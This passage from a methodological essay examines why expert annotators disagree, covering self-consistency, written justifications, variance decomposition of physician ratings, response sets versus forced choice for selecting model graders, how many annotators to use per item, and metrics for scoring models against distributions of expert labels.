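The gap was widest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers often treat as an objective task. It was about 6 points for offensive language. The annotators were crowd workers labeling items chosen because they were divisive, so the proportions may be quite different for experts.

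Abercrombie and colleagues proposed sorting items by whether annotators agree with each other and whether each gives the same answer when labeling an item again. If annotators disagree with each other but are individually consistent, the item probably reflects different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. Of the 200 items, 14.5% fell into the first group and 36.5% into the second.

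They then asked two postdoctoral researchers to label items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and found no significant relationship between those labels and the agreement figures. The researchers also struggled to agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 on the best task and 0.02 on the worst. The sorting scheme may be wrong, or people may be bad at recognising why an item is divisive, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

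Experts also contradict themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier results for pathologists who re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts), and 53% of cases of benign tissue with abnormal-looking cells. A pathologist who is consistent on clear cases but changes their mind on borderline ones isn't necessarily careless. If every reversal counted as a mistake, nearly half of the borderline cases would contain one.

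An annotator who gives the same answer twice may still be mistaken, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again two weeks later. If the gap is short, annotators may also remember their first answer, and Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew. They searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement, so for most datasets nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from annotators who would change their own answers.

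### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Reasons can expose a mistake that an annotator would otherwise repeat. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around this idea for natural language inference. In this task, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

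Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items on which other people had already disagreed. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the pairs, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. A label counted as an error on an item if nobody who had chosen it approved their own explanation the second time.

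The annotators had originally given 878 different labels across the 500 items, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors by this rule. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 but left most of the variation in place, with the average number of labels per item falling from 1.76 to 1.50.

In one example, the premise describes an avenue that runs less than three blocks to the sea, and the hypothesis is that "the sea isn't even three blocks away". Most annotators chose entailment, but one also chose neutral because the speaker's location is unknown, and both labels passed validation.

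Another item shows that whether a label counts as an error can depend on who checks it. The premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that one can cost as much as $5. An annotator who chose contradiction later rejected their own explanation, so the label counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. A rule requiring approval from at least two of the other three would have kept this label but rejected 236 others, nearly twice as many as the original rule did.

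Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the dataset in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that the odds of someone rejecting their own label varied far more between annotators than between items. On the log-odds scale of their model, the standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. An annotator one standard deviation above average had about 3.3 times the average annotator's odds of rejecting their own label.

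Chew and colleagues' analysis of all the judgments suggests that this mainly reflects differences in how strictly the annotators judged, rather than carelessness by some of them in the first round. Who wrote an explanation had little effect on whether it passed (a standard deviation of 0.13), while who judged it had a large effect (1.08). Some of the 129 errors may therefore be sound labels from strict annotators, and a lenient annotator's mistakes may have gone undetected. With only four annotators, these estimates are rough.

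Chew and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that annotators have stable interpretations of their own. On items the researchers classed as ambiguous, annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus but only 0.68 times the odds of rejecting their own label. The first figure is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations, but the second is harder to dismiss.

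*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that the four annotators used the labels differently. One chose neutral most often and entailment least often, and another chose contradiction most often. A stable preference may still be a bad habit. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a crude shortcut or are both novices.

The method is laborious. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried several faster ways to find the same errors, each of which ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. When they ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors. Deleting those 100 labels would have removed more sound labels than mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat a minority answer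 as an error by default.

Ranking labels by the other annotators' approval put 47 errors in the top 100, and ranking them with GPT-4, which was given the explanations, put 46 there. Methods that tracked how a small model learned each label found 18 to 24. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, but what counts as an error would still depend on how strict each annotator is.

### Dividing up the variation

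Variance decomposition works with labels that a project already has. Like the intraclass correlation, it splits the variation into named sources and a residual, and it can include a source such as the criterion that annotators apply:

label = overall average + annotator effect + criterion effect + residual

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. Level noise means that some judges are stricter on average than others. Pattern noise means that a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than usual on particular cases, as when one physician might always fail a reply that omits drug interactions. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times, from tiredness, mood or distraction.

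The first two are stable, so a legitimate difference in standards would appear in them, but so would a stable misunderstanding. Occasion noise includes momentary slips and wavering over borderline cases.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applied the method to 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. HealthBench is a benchmark for medical chatbots, and each judgment records whether a physician thought a reply met one written criterion. The physicians judged 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of them.

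The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the labels, the criterion explained 15.8%, and 81.8% was residual. Level noise was therefore small, unlike among the psychiatrists, who used different parts of their five-point scale. Excluding harsh or lenient physicians would have done little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

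They interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which somewhat overstates both. Their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between good and bad replies that any two physicians would recognise. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction, because for yes/no labels the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of annotators disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting level noise, pattern and occasion noise together account for about 60% of the variance, and differences between cases for about 22%. The largest part of the disagreement, by far, is still specific to the case.

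Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that would predict which cases split. They compared 26 medical specialties in pairs and found no significant difference in any of the 300 comparisons. A model that used surface features such as length and wording scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5, and a model that used the meaning of the text scored 0.485. These results are weak partly because each case had only two physicians, so the only possible outcomes were "split" and "not split". Even someone who knew the exact chance of a split on every case would often predict the outcome incorrectly.

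The clearest pattern came from a separate exercise in which physicians had tagged the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible when more information could fix it, as with missing context or unclear phrasing, and irreducible when the question has no settled answer in medicine.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases that split | Odds of a split, compared with none |
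|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context was associated with 2.55 times the odds of disagreement, while recognised medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. The 95% interval for ambiguity, 0.82 to 1.25, rules out a doubling of the odds but not a modest effect. If the link with missing context is causal, benchmark builders could prevent some disagreements by adding details such as a patient's age or current medication to the conversation. They couldn't expect to prevent most disagreements this way, because the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

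The result for medical ambiguity reflects physicians' judgments of whether a reply met a criterion, not their choice of treatment, where an unsettled question might well divide them. Physicians who all know that a question is open can readily agree on whether a reply admits it. The tags also required consensus, so they would miss cases where physicians disagree about whether the medicine is settled. The comparison doesn't adjust for the criterion, so some of the extra disagreement may come from criteria that are harder to apply, and not from the missing context.

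### Why two graders per case are not enough

In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians, and no physician judged the same case twice. Almost every disagreement is therefore one vote against one, and the data can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

When each physician judges a case only once, the labels for that case can't distinguish a stable difference in standards from inconsistency. Half the physicians might always think the reply meets the criterion while the other half never do. Or every physician might be undecided and equally likely to give either answer on a given day. In both scenarios, two physicians who each judge the case once will disagree half the time.

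Adding physicians doesn't solve this, because a thousand of them would give about 500 votes each way in either scenario. The difference appears only when the same physicians judge the case again, because in the first scenario nobody changes their answer and in the second about half do.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40% of the residual. They base this estimate on pathologists who repeated only 53% of their borderline diagnoses, and say they have no repeated judgments to check it against.

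Having each of the 186 physicians judge 20 cases a second time would have added only about 6% to the grading work. Researchers could have used the 3,720 repeat judgments to estimate how often physicians change their minds, to within a couple of percentage points, and from that, how much of the disagreement was stable. They would still have had to ask the physicians for their reasons to find out whether the stable part reflected defensible standards or repeated mistakes.

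## Asking experts for more than one choice, and how many experts to ask

Repeat judgments and written reasons help explain why experts disagree. But some disagreements arise only because the question asks for a single label, and dataset builders can avoid these by letting experts give a fuller answer.

### Four forms of answer

Most datasets use forced choice, which is quick and makes the votes easy to count, but an expert who finds two options acceptable can report only one. With a response set, the expert marks every option they consider acceptable. VariErr NLI allowed its four annotators to do this, and the nine yes/no questions in the procurement study had much the same effect.

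On a scale, an expert picks a position between two extremes, such as 1 to 5 for how safe a reply is. Middle values are hard to interpret, because a 3 can mean that the reply is mediocre or that the expert isn't sure. Experts also use the same scale differently, as the psychiatrists did. Some translation researchers therefore ask experts to mark errors instead of giving a score. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark each error in a text and classify it as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into a score. Some translators were still harsher than others, probably because some considered an error major that others considered minor.

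An expert can also state a probability for each option, which suits questions where the evidence is incomplete. A dermatologist who puts 70% on melanoma thinks that one diagnosis is right but doesn't know which, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Response sets suit questions with more than one good answer, because an expert can fully accept several options. For example, an analyst may accept both "positive" and "neutral" for a sentence without being uncertain about either.

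### What a forced choice hides

Suppose two analysts must say whether the chief executive's sentence about margins and European orders is good news, yes or no, and both think either answer is defensible. If one ticks "yes" and the other "no", they count as disagreeing, although they read the sentence the same way. If both tick "yes", they count as agreeing, just like two analysts who would both have rejected "no". If they choose at random, they will match half the time.

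*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" to describe items where an annotator may find several answers correct. The paper models how annotators vote on such items. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the model most fully.

The model treats one item at a time and starts from each annotator's response set, the options they would consistently accept when working carefully. For a yes/no item, the response set can be only yes, only no, or both. Researchers would like to know the distribution θ*, which gives the share of annotators with each response set.

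Annotators sometimes make mistakes, so the set of choices they report can differ from their true set, the choices they consider acceptable. An error matrix E contains the probability of reporting each set given each true set. Multiplying E by θ*, the distribution of true sets, gives the distribution of reported sets.

Under forced choice, annotators must then pick one option from their set. A second matrix, F, contains the probability of picking each option from each set. Someone who accepts only "yes" picks "yes" for certain, while someone who accepts both might pick either. The votes that a researcher sees are the product of all three:

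O = F(Eθ*)

Two very different panels can produce the same votes. For now, we assume that annotators make no mistakes and that those who accept both answers pick each one half the time.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only "no" | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 80% |
| **Forced-choice votes for "yes"** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Find "yes" acceptable | 60% | 100% |
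| Find "no" acceptable | 40% | 80% |

In panel B, "yes" gets votes from the 20% of analysts who accept nothing else and from half of the other 80%, for a total of 60%. Panel A is deeply divided, while everyone in panel B would accept "yes". Any agreement coefficient calculated from the votes would still be the same for both panels.

The last two rows of the table show a multi-label target, the share of annotators who accept each option. Unlike the shares in a soft label, these can add up to more than 100%. They matter when someone has to act on the labels. For example, if a news service tags a sentence as good news when at least 70% of analysts accept "yes", it should tag panel B's sentence but not panel A's.

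Oversights can be just as hard to detect. Suppose one in ten of the panel B analysts who accept both answers overlooks one, and that half of those who do so report only "yes" and half only "no". The reported sets are then 24% only "yes", 4% only "no" and 72% both, while the forced-choice votes are still 60% to 40%.

These votes would fit infinitely many panels, since anywhere from 0% to 80% of annotators could accept both answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no slips, their response sets can be recovered from forced-choice votes only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that each set an annotator might hold has its own option. A yes/no question becomes fully specified if it gains a "maybe" option and an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. When annotators compare two texts, "tie" can serve as this option. If "maybe" is left undefined,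 annotators who haven't understood the item could also choose it.

The model assumes that all annotators have the same error rates and the same habits when choosing between acceptable options, which is probably false. VariErr NLI's annotators differed widely in how strictly they judged explanations, and a strict annotator would presumably also report smaller response sets. Collecting response sets removes one source of artificial disagreement but may add differences in strictness as another, unless the instructions define how good an option must be to count as acceptable.

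### Choosing a model grader

Forced choice is a particular problem when developers select a model grader, a language model that rates other models' answers in place of people. Developers usually collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, take the majority vote, and prefer the grader that matches that vote most often.

Suppose one candidate has the same response sets as panel B but picks "yes" only a quarter of the time when it accepts both answers. It votes "yes" 40% of the time (20% plus a quarter of 80%), so its most common answer is "no", unlike the panel's majority. A second candidate resembles panel A and votes "yes" 60% of the time. The usual procedure would choose the second candidate because it matches panel B's votes perfectly, even though it rejects "yes" in 40% of its answers and no analyst in panel B rejects it.

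Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as candidate graders. The tasks involved rating properties such as the relevance, fluency and factual consistency of a text. An earlier draft with eight models describes the design in more detail. Each model answered every item ten times, both under forced choice and with response sets. The researchers then used each of several agreement measures to pick the best grader for each task, and checked how well the chosen graders did two jobs.

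One job was content filtering, where the grader decides which outputs to block. The score was how often its decisions matched the human annotators'. The other was estimating the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity, and the score was the gap between the grader's estimate and the human one. In both jobs, an item counted as having the property if the share of annotators accepting that label reached a threshold, which the researchers varied.

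Graders chosen with standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In the first version of the paper, which used five models and one dataset of online comments, the gap was up to 34%.

The draft also explains this loss by estimating how often each model would have accepted the positive label on items where it chose the negative one. This rate would be 0 in panel A and 1 in panel B. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across three models, so models that detect the same ambiguity can make quite different forced choices. On this task, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the inference tasks, by contrast, Cohen's kappa selected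 the right grader.

These results depend on a large assumption about how human annotators would respond. The original datasets contained only forced-choice votes, so the researchers had to construct the human response sets. They varied how often an annotator who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using a range of plausible values taken from the models. Nobody yet knows whether human annotators fall in that range. The two jobs also favor response sets by design, because the correct decision in each was defined by the labels annotators accept. If a developer wants to predict which option most people would pick when they have to pick one, forced-choice votes are the right target.

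The experiments still support Guerdan and colleagues' advice to fully specify the task where possible and otherwise collect response sets. Evaluators can then compare a grader's multi-label shares with the annotators' using mean squared error, the average squared gap between the two.

If a dataset already consists of forced-choice votes, its builders can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample and use it to estimate F. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete response sets. If even that is impossible, the researchers suggest comparing the grader's distribution of votes, rather than its majority labels, with that of the humans. The best such measure worked well when no more than about 20 to 30% of the annotators who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

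Response sets take more thought than single choices, so each answer may cost more. That makes the number of experts per item more pressing.

### More items or more annotators

A project with a budget for 3,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 3,000 items, or ten ratings from different annotators for each of 300 items. Most projects use three to five annotators per item, largely by convention.

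*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) shows what a small group of annotators can miss. The researchers collected 40 ratings for each of 24 safety questions about 990 chatbot conversations, from annotators in India and the United States. On about a quarter of the conversations, the annotators were split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. If 22 of 40 annotators consider a reply unsafe, a random three of them will have an "unsafe" majority only 58% of the time, and a random five only 60%, so the gold label for such a conversation is close to random.

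More annotators wouldn't make every answer dependable. Of 19 people who took part again four months later, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times out of at most 24,750 answers. The number of annotators needed also depends on who they are. Annotators in India differed from one another about twice as much as those in the United States.

With a fixed number of ratings, adding annotators per item means having fewer items, and Riley and colleagues found that this makes rankings of translation systems less stable. Their data covered 181 documents, translated by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese, and three professional translators rated every translation. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate pairs of smaller studies. They counted a pair as stable only if every significant difference between systems in the first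 study went in the same direction in the second. At the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

A little algebra explains why. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average difference in quality between two systems. That difference varies from document to document with variance V_d, and annotators' scores for the same document add a variance V_a. With N documents and K annotators for each, the variance of the estimate is

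V_d/N + V_a/(NK)

If the total number of ratings is fixed at B = NK, this equals (K × V_d + V_a)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. Rating a new document helps average out both kinds of variation, while a second rating of the same document reduces only the annotators' part. If V_d and V_a are equal, the overall variance is 50% larger with two annotators per document than with one.

The translators largely agreed on how the systems ranked overall, even though they disagreed about individual translations. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical orders. Between pairs of translators, it averaged 0.29 on single documents in Chinese, but 0.85 when they ranked the systems over all the documents they had both rated.

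The formula treats documents as free, which is reasonable for news articles but not for a benchmark whose items experts must write. If an item costs C_i to produce and a rating costs C_r, the best number of annotators becomes

K = √(V_a × C_i / (V_d × C_r))

If the variances are equal and an item costs as much as nine ratings, the best number of ratings per item is three. Riley and colleagues also acknowledge that their result has limits, since they had at most three ratings per item, all from experienced professionals, and looked only at rankings.

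### When many annotators per item pay off

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile. Using statistical distributions fitted to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, they simulated human answers and two systems, one with exactly the same distribution of answers as the humans and one slightly off. They then checked how much data a statistical test would need to tell the two systems apart.

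Mean absolute error required at least 25 annotators per item, even with 1,000 items. This measure compares the system's average answer with the human average on each item, so it tests whether the system reproduces the human view of every item. That is much harder to establish than which system is better overall.

Adding test items can't make up for poor estimates of how experts would answer each one. Suppose 60% of analysts would answer "yes" to every item in a test. One system correctly predicts 60% and another predicts 70%. With three annotators per item, the observed share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Over many items, the first system's average error is 23.04 percentage points and the second's is 22.96, so the worse system scores slightly better. Adding items would only make this wrong result more certain. With 30 annotators per item, the errors are about 7 and 11 points, and the better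 system scores better. Its 7 points of error are the sampling floor, which is the error that even a perfect predictor shows when a limited number of annotators label each item.

Homan and colleagues found that another measure benefits more from extra items. It counts the items on which one system comes closer than the other to the human average. If the two systems' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, and a new set of annotators changes the first to 0.11, the first system is still closer. Small errors in the averages often don't affect the count, so paying for more precise averages helps less.

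Homan and colleagues' simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person, but in real projects the same annotators rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings in two ways, either drawing new annotators for each item or keeping the same annotators across items. They used DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and a collection of social media comments that annotators had rated for toxicity in batches of 20.

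The table gives the number of annotators per item that worked best at the smallest budget with a significant result. The total number of ratings is in brackets.

| Data and measure | New annotators for each item | Same annotators across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 40 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) |
| DICES, accuracy | 40 (5,000) | 40 (5,000) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 9 (500) | 20 (1,000) |
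| Toxicity, accuracy | 1 (500) | 1 (2,500) |

Using the same annotators for every item raises the number of annotators needed, because a strict annotator is strict on every item. That strictness doesn't average out over more items, so only adding annotators reduces its effect.

The jump from 40 to 100 may not hold in general. One hundred was the highest number tested, so the optimum could be higher. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 100 per item covers only ten conversations, which is enough to detect a difference on those kinds of conversation but too few to represent everything users might ask. The two simulated systems were also far apart, since the researchers scrambled 30% of the weaker one's answers. When they scrambled 20%, the best number of ratings per item rose only from 80 to 100, even though the budget rose from 1,000 to 2,500.

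The toxicity figures are weaker evidence because only five people rated each comment, so a simulated panel of 20 draws repeatedly on the same five people. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five annotators, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. So one annotator per item may look sufficient for accuracy partly because the data contain so few annotators.

The disagreement with the translation study is smaller than it seems. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system is better on average. In their recommended design, each translator rates every system's version of a document, so a harsh translator lowers all the scores together and barely affects the ranking. For German, this design made rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without regard to document or system. In the simulation by Pandita and colleagues, separately drawn groups of people represent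 the human answers and each system, so differences in strictness don't cancel.

A project that only has to rank systems by average quality should therefore spend its money on more items. If it has to show how experts split on each item, or whether a system predicts that split, it needs many experts per item.

### What a small group of experts can provide

Asking twenty-five experts about each item is impractical for most professional tasks. The skin-lesion study had six experts per item, the mental-health study had three, and nearly all HealthBench cases had only two. Even ten experts give only a rough estimate of how opinion in the profession divides on an item. If it is evenly split, the share of a panel that says "yes" has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three experts, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

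It can help to have some sentences labelled once and others labelled by every analyst. Suppose ten analysts can each label 400 sentences. The project could have 3,000 sentences labelled once and 100 labelled by all ten, instead of giving every sentence to three or four analysts. The first group would be large enough to rank systems by how often they match an analyst, provided that each analyst's share of the sentences is chosen at random. The second would show how often analysts in the profession disagree, and roughly how their labels are divided. If the analysts gave both a forced choice and a response set on those 100 sentences, the project could also estimate how they choose between acceptable answers. They should work alone at this stage, because discussing a sentence before labelling it would make their opinions less independent.

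Response sets also collect more information from each expert. In panel B, any one analyst has an 80% chance of revealing that both answers are acceptable, which a forced choice cannot show. In panel A, every analyst accepts just one answer, so finding the split requires asking at least two analysts.

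## Scoring a system against a spread of expert answers

When several experts have labelled each item, developers can use the soft label, meaning the share of experts who chose each option, as the answer key and ask a model for a probability on every option. The score then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts' shares, which developers can calculate in several ways.

The ten analysts' labels for the chief executive's sentence split 0.6 positive, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 negative. Suppose model B predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while model C predicts 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Accuracy depends only on each model's top answer, so B counts as right and C as wrong. C scores better on most measures that use all the probabilities.

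### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Let pₖ be the share of experts who chose label k and qₖ the model's probability for it. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps:

Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

This distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. B scores 0.38 + 0.29 + 0.09 = 0.76 and C scores 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.50.

Soft accuracy measures the overlap instead, as Σ min(pₖ, qₖ). *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from satellite imaging, where one patch of ground can be part land and part water. B's overlap with the analysts is 0.62 and C's is 0.75. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank models identically, but soft accuracy is easier to explain to a client, as in "75% of the distribution is right."

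Wasserstein distance, unlike the previous two measures, takes the order of the labels into account. It multiplies each amount of probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves, then adds the results. To turn the analysts' distribution into C's, 0.10 must move one step, from positive to neutral, and 0.15 must move two steps, from positive to negative, for a total of 0.40. B's total is 0.47. C's lead over B is narrower on this measure because C puts too much probability on negative.

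Cross-entropy and KL divergence use logarithms:

cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

KL = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the experts' labels, is 0.96 for B and 0.15 for C. B's is so high because it assigns 1% probability to "neutral", which three in ten analysts chose.

Which verdict matters depends on how the user will use the output. A news service that must attach one tag to the sentence should prefer B, because B's "positive" matches six analysts in ten and C's "neutral" matches three. A fund that wants to know which statements investors may read in different ways should prefer C. C overstates the disagreement, but B shows almost none.

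### Why cross-entropy lost ground

Earlier editions of LeWiDi, a series of competitions on learning from disagreement, used cross-entropy to score predicted distributions. The organisers dropped it for the third edition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Rizzi and colleagues that found several counterintuitive properties of cross-entropy.

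Cross-entropy includes the experts' own entropy, so even a perfect prediction scores above zero when experts disagree. A model that predicts the analysts' shares exactly scores 0.90, which looks worse than the 0.69 for a model that puts only 50% on the right answer to a unanimous item. KL divergence removes this problem by subtracting the experts' entropy.

KL still has no upper limit. Suppose model D predicts 0.69, 0.31 and 0. That is close to the analysts' shares, but D gives "negative" zero probability and one analyst chose it, so D's KL is infinite. Evaluators usually replace zeros with a small number, and the score then depends on the number they pick. With 0.001, D's KL is about 0.37, between C's and B's. With one in a million, it is about 1.06, worse than both.

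| Measure | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Manhattan distance | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Squared distance | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0.96 | 0.15 | Infinite |

LeWiDi-2025 used Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the scale. It is 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 and 10 on a scale from −5 to 5, so raw scores can't be compared between datasets whose scales have different ranges.

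Cross-entropy does have the important advantage of being a proper scoring rule, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines as a rule whose expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The Brier score, based on squared distance, is also proper, but Manhattan distance is not, and this matters when labels are few. Suppose the answer key is the answer of one analyst drawn at random from a group that splits 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that predicts this split has an expected Manhattan distance of 1.08, which is worse than overconfident B's 0.82. Its expected Brier score is 0.54, which is better than B's 0.78.

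Squared distance therefore looks like the better default for small panels, and it never becomes infinite. For ordered labels, *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), a paper on peer review, describes the ranked probability score. This score squares the gaps between running totals of probability, so it is proper and sensitive to how far apart the labels are.

### Does the choice change which model wins?

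Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, used four datasets to compare five models designed to capture individual annotators' views. The models' rankings changed with the metric, and none was consistently best even on a single metric.

Some measures are nearly interchangeable. Kurniawan and colleagues generated random human and model distributions and calculated how closely the measures correlated. With ten options, soft accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.94 with a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, but only 0.18 to 0.73 with ordinary accuracy. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a variant of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it can't become infinite.

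Measures that rank models alike can still give different impressions of how well a model does. If people split evenly between two answers and a model predicts 20% and 80%, Kurniawan and colleagues calculate a soft accuracy of 0.7, while the Jensen-Shannon score is above 0.9. Someone who saw only the second number might think the model was almost perfect.

They also tested which measures agree with experts' preferences. Practising lawyers read requests for legal help and marked which of 33 areas of law applied. They then saw two sets of shares, one from other lawyers and one from a model, without being told which was which, and picked the more accurate one, both, or neither. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's score and how often the lawyers chose its prediction.

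The Jensen-Shannon score had the highest correlation with human preference, at 0.69. A version of soft accuracy for items with several labels had 0.61, and its conventional counterpart, which ignores the shares, had 0.44. A measure of whether the model is uncertain on the same items as the lawyers had −0.20. Only the top two correlations were statistically significant. The researchers claim in the abstract that their proposed soft metric correlates best, but their own figures don't support this. They recommend reporting both soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score, and the gap between the two correlations is small for a test on one dataset.

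### The sampling floor

All these measures treat the observed share of experts who gave each answer as the true share, so every score includes the sampling floor. We can calculate the size of this floor for a single item.

Suppose 60% of all qualified analysts would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and a model predicts exactly 60%. If five analysts label the question and k of them say yes, the Manhattan distance between the model's prediction and the five labels' distribution is 2 × |k/5 − 0.6|. The factor of 2 is there because any error on "yes" comes with an equal error on "no".

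| Analysts saying yes | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

Weighting each distance by its probability gives an average of 0.33. This floor falls to 0.24 with ten analysts and 0.08 with a hundred. For a yes/no item with n annotators and a true share p of yes answers, the floor is roughly 1.6 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many annotators. The floor is zero on items where everyone agrees, so a dataset with more disagreement will make every model look worse.

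Subtracting the floor doesn't recover a model's true error. A second model that predicts 75% has a true Manhattan distance of 0.30, and its expected score against five analysts is 0.43. Subtracting 0.33 leaves only 0.10, so sampling noise hides most of the difference between a perfect model and a clearly flawed one.

Squared distance has an exact correction. With n independent annotators, the expected score is the true squared distance plus (1 − Σpₖ²)/n, whatever the model predicts. An evaluator can subtract an unbiased estimate of that extra term, which is the share of annotator pairs that disagree, divided by n. For the ten analysts it is 0.60/10 = 0.06. The corrected score can be negative on a single item, but the errors average out over many items.

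For other measures, evaluators can compare the model with a realistic human reference. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, did this with ChaosNLI, a set of inference items with 100 labels each. They drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and scored the resulting label shares against the full set, as if they were a model's predictions. Two such samples had almost identical patterns of error. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, made far more large errors, so sampling alone could not explain its poor score. However, because the 20 votes were part of the 100, the human reference looks about a fifth more accurate than 20 new annotators would.

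### One expert at a time

An evaluator can score a system against each expert's labels separately and average the scores, without estimating the distribution of expert answers. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend this method in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. Where there is no objective answer, they define a system's usefulness as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater, and prove that even one rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of it. More raters make the estimate more precise.

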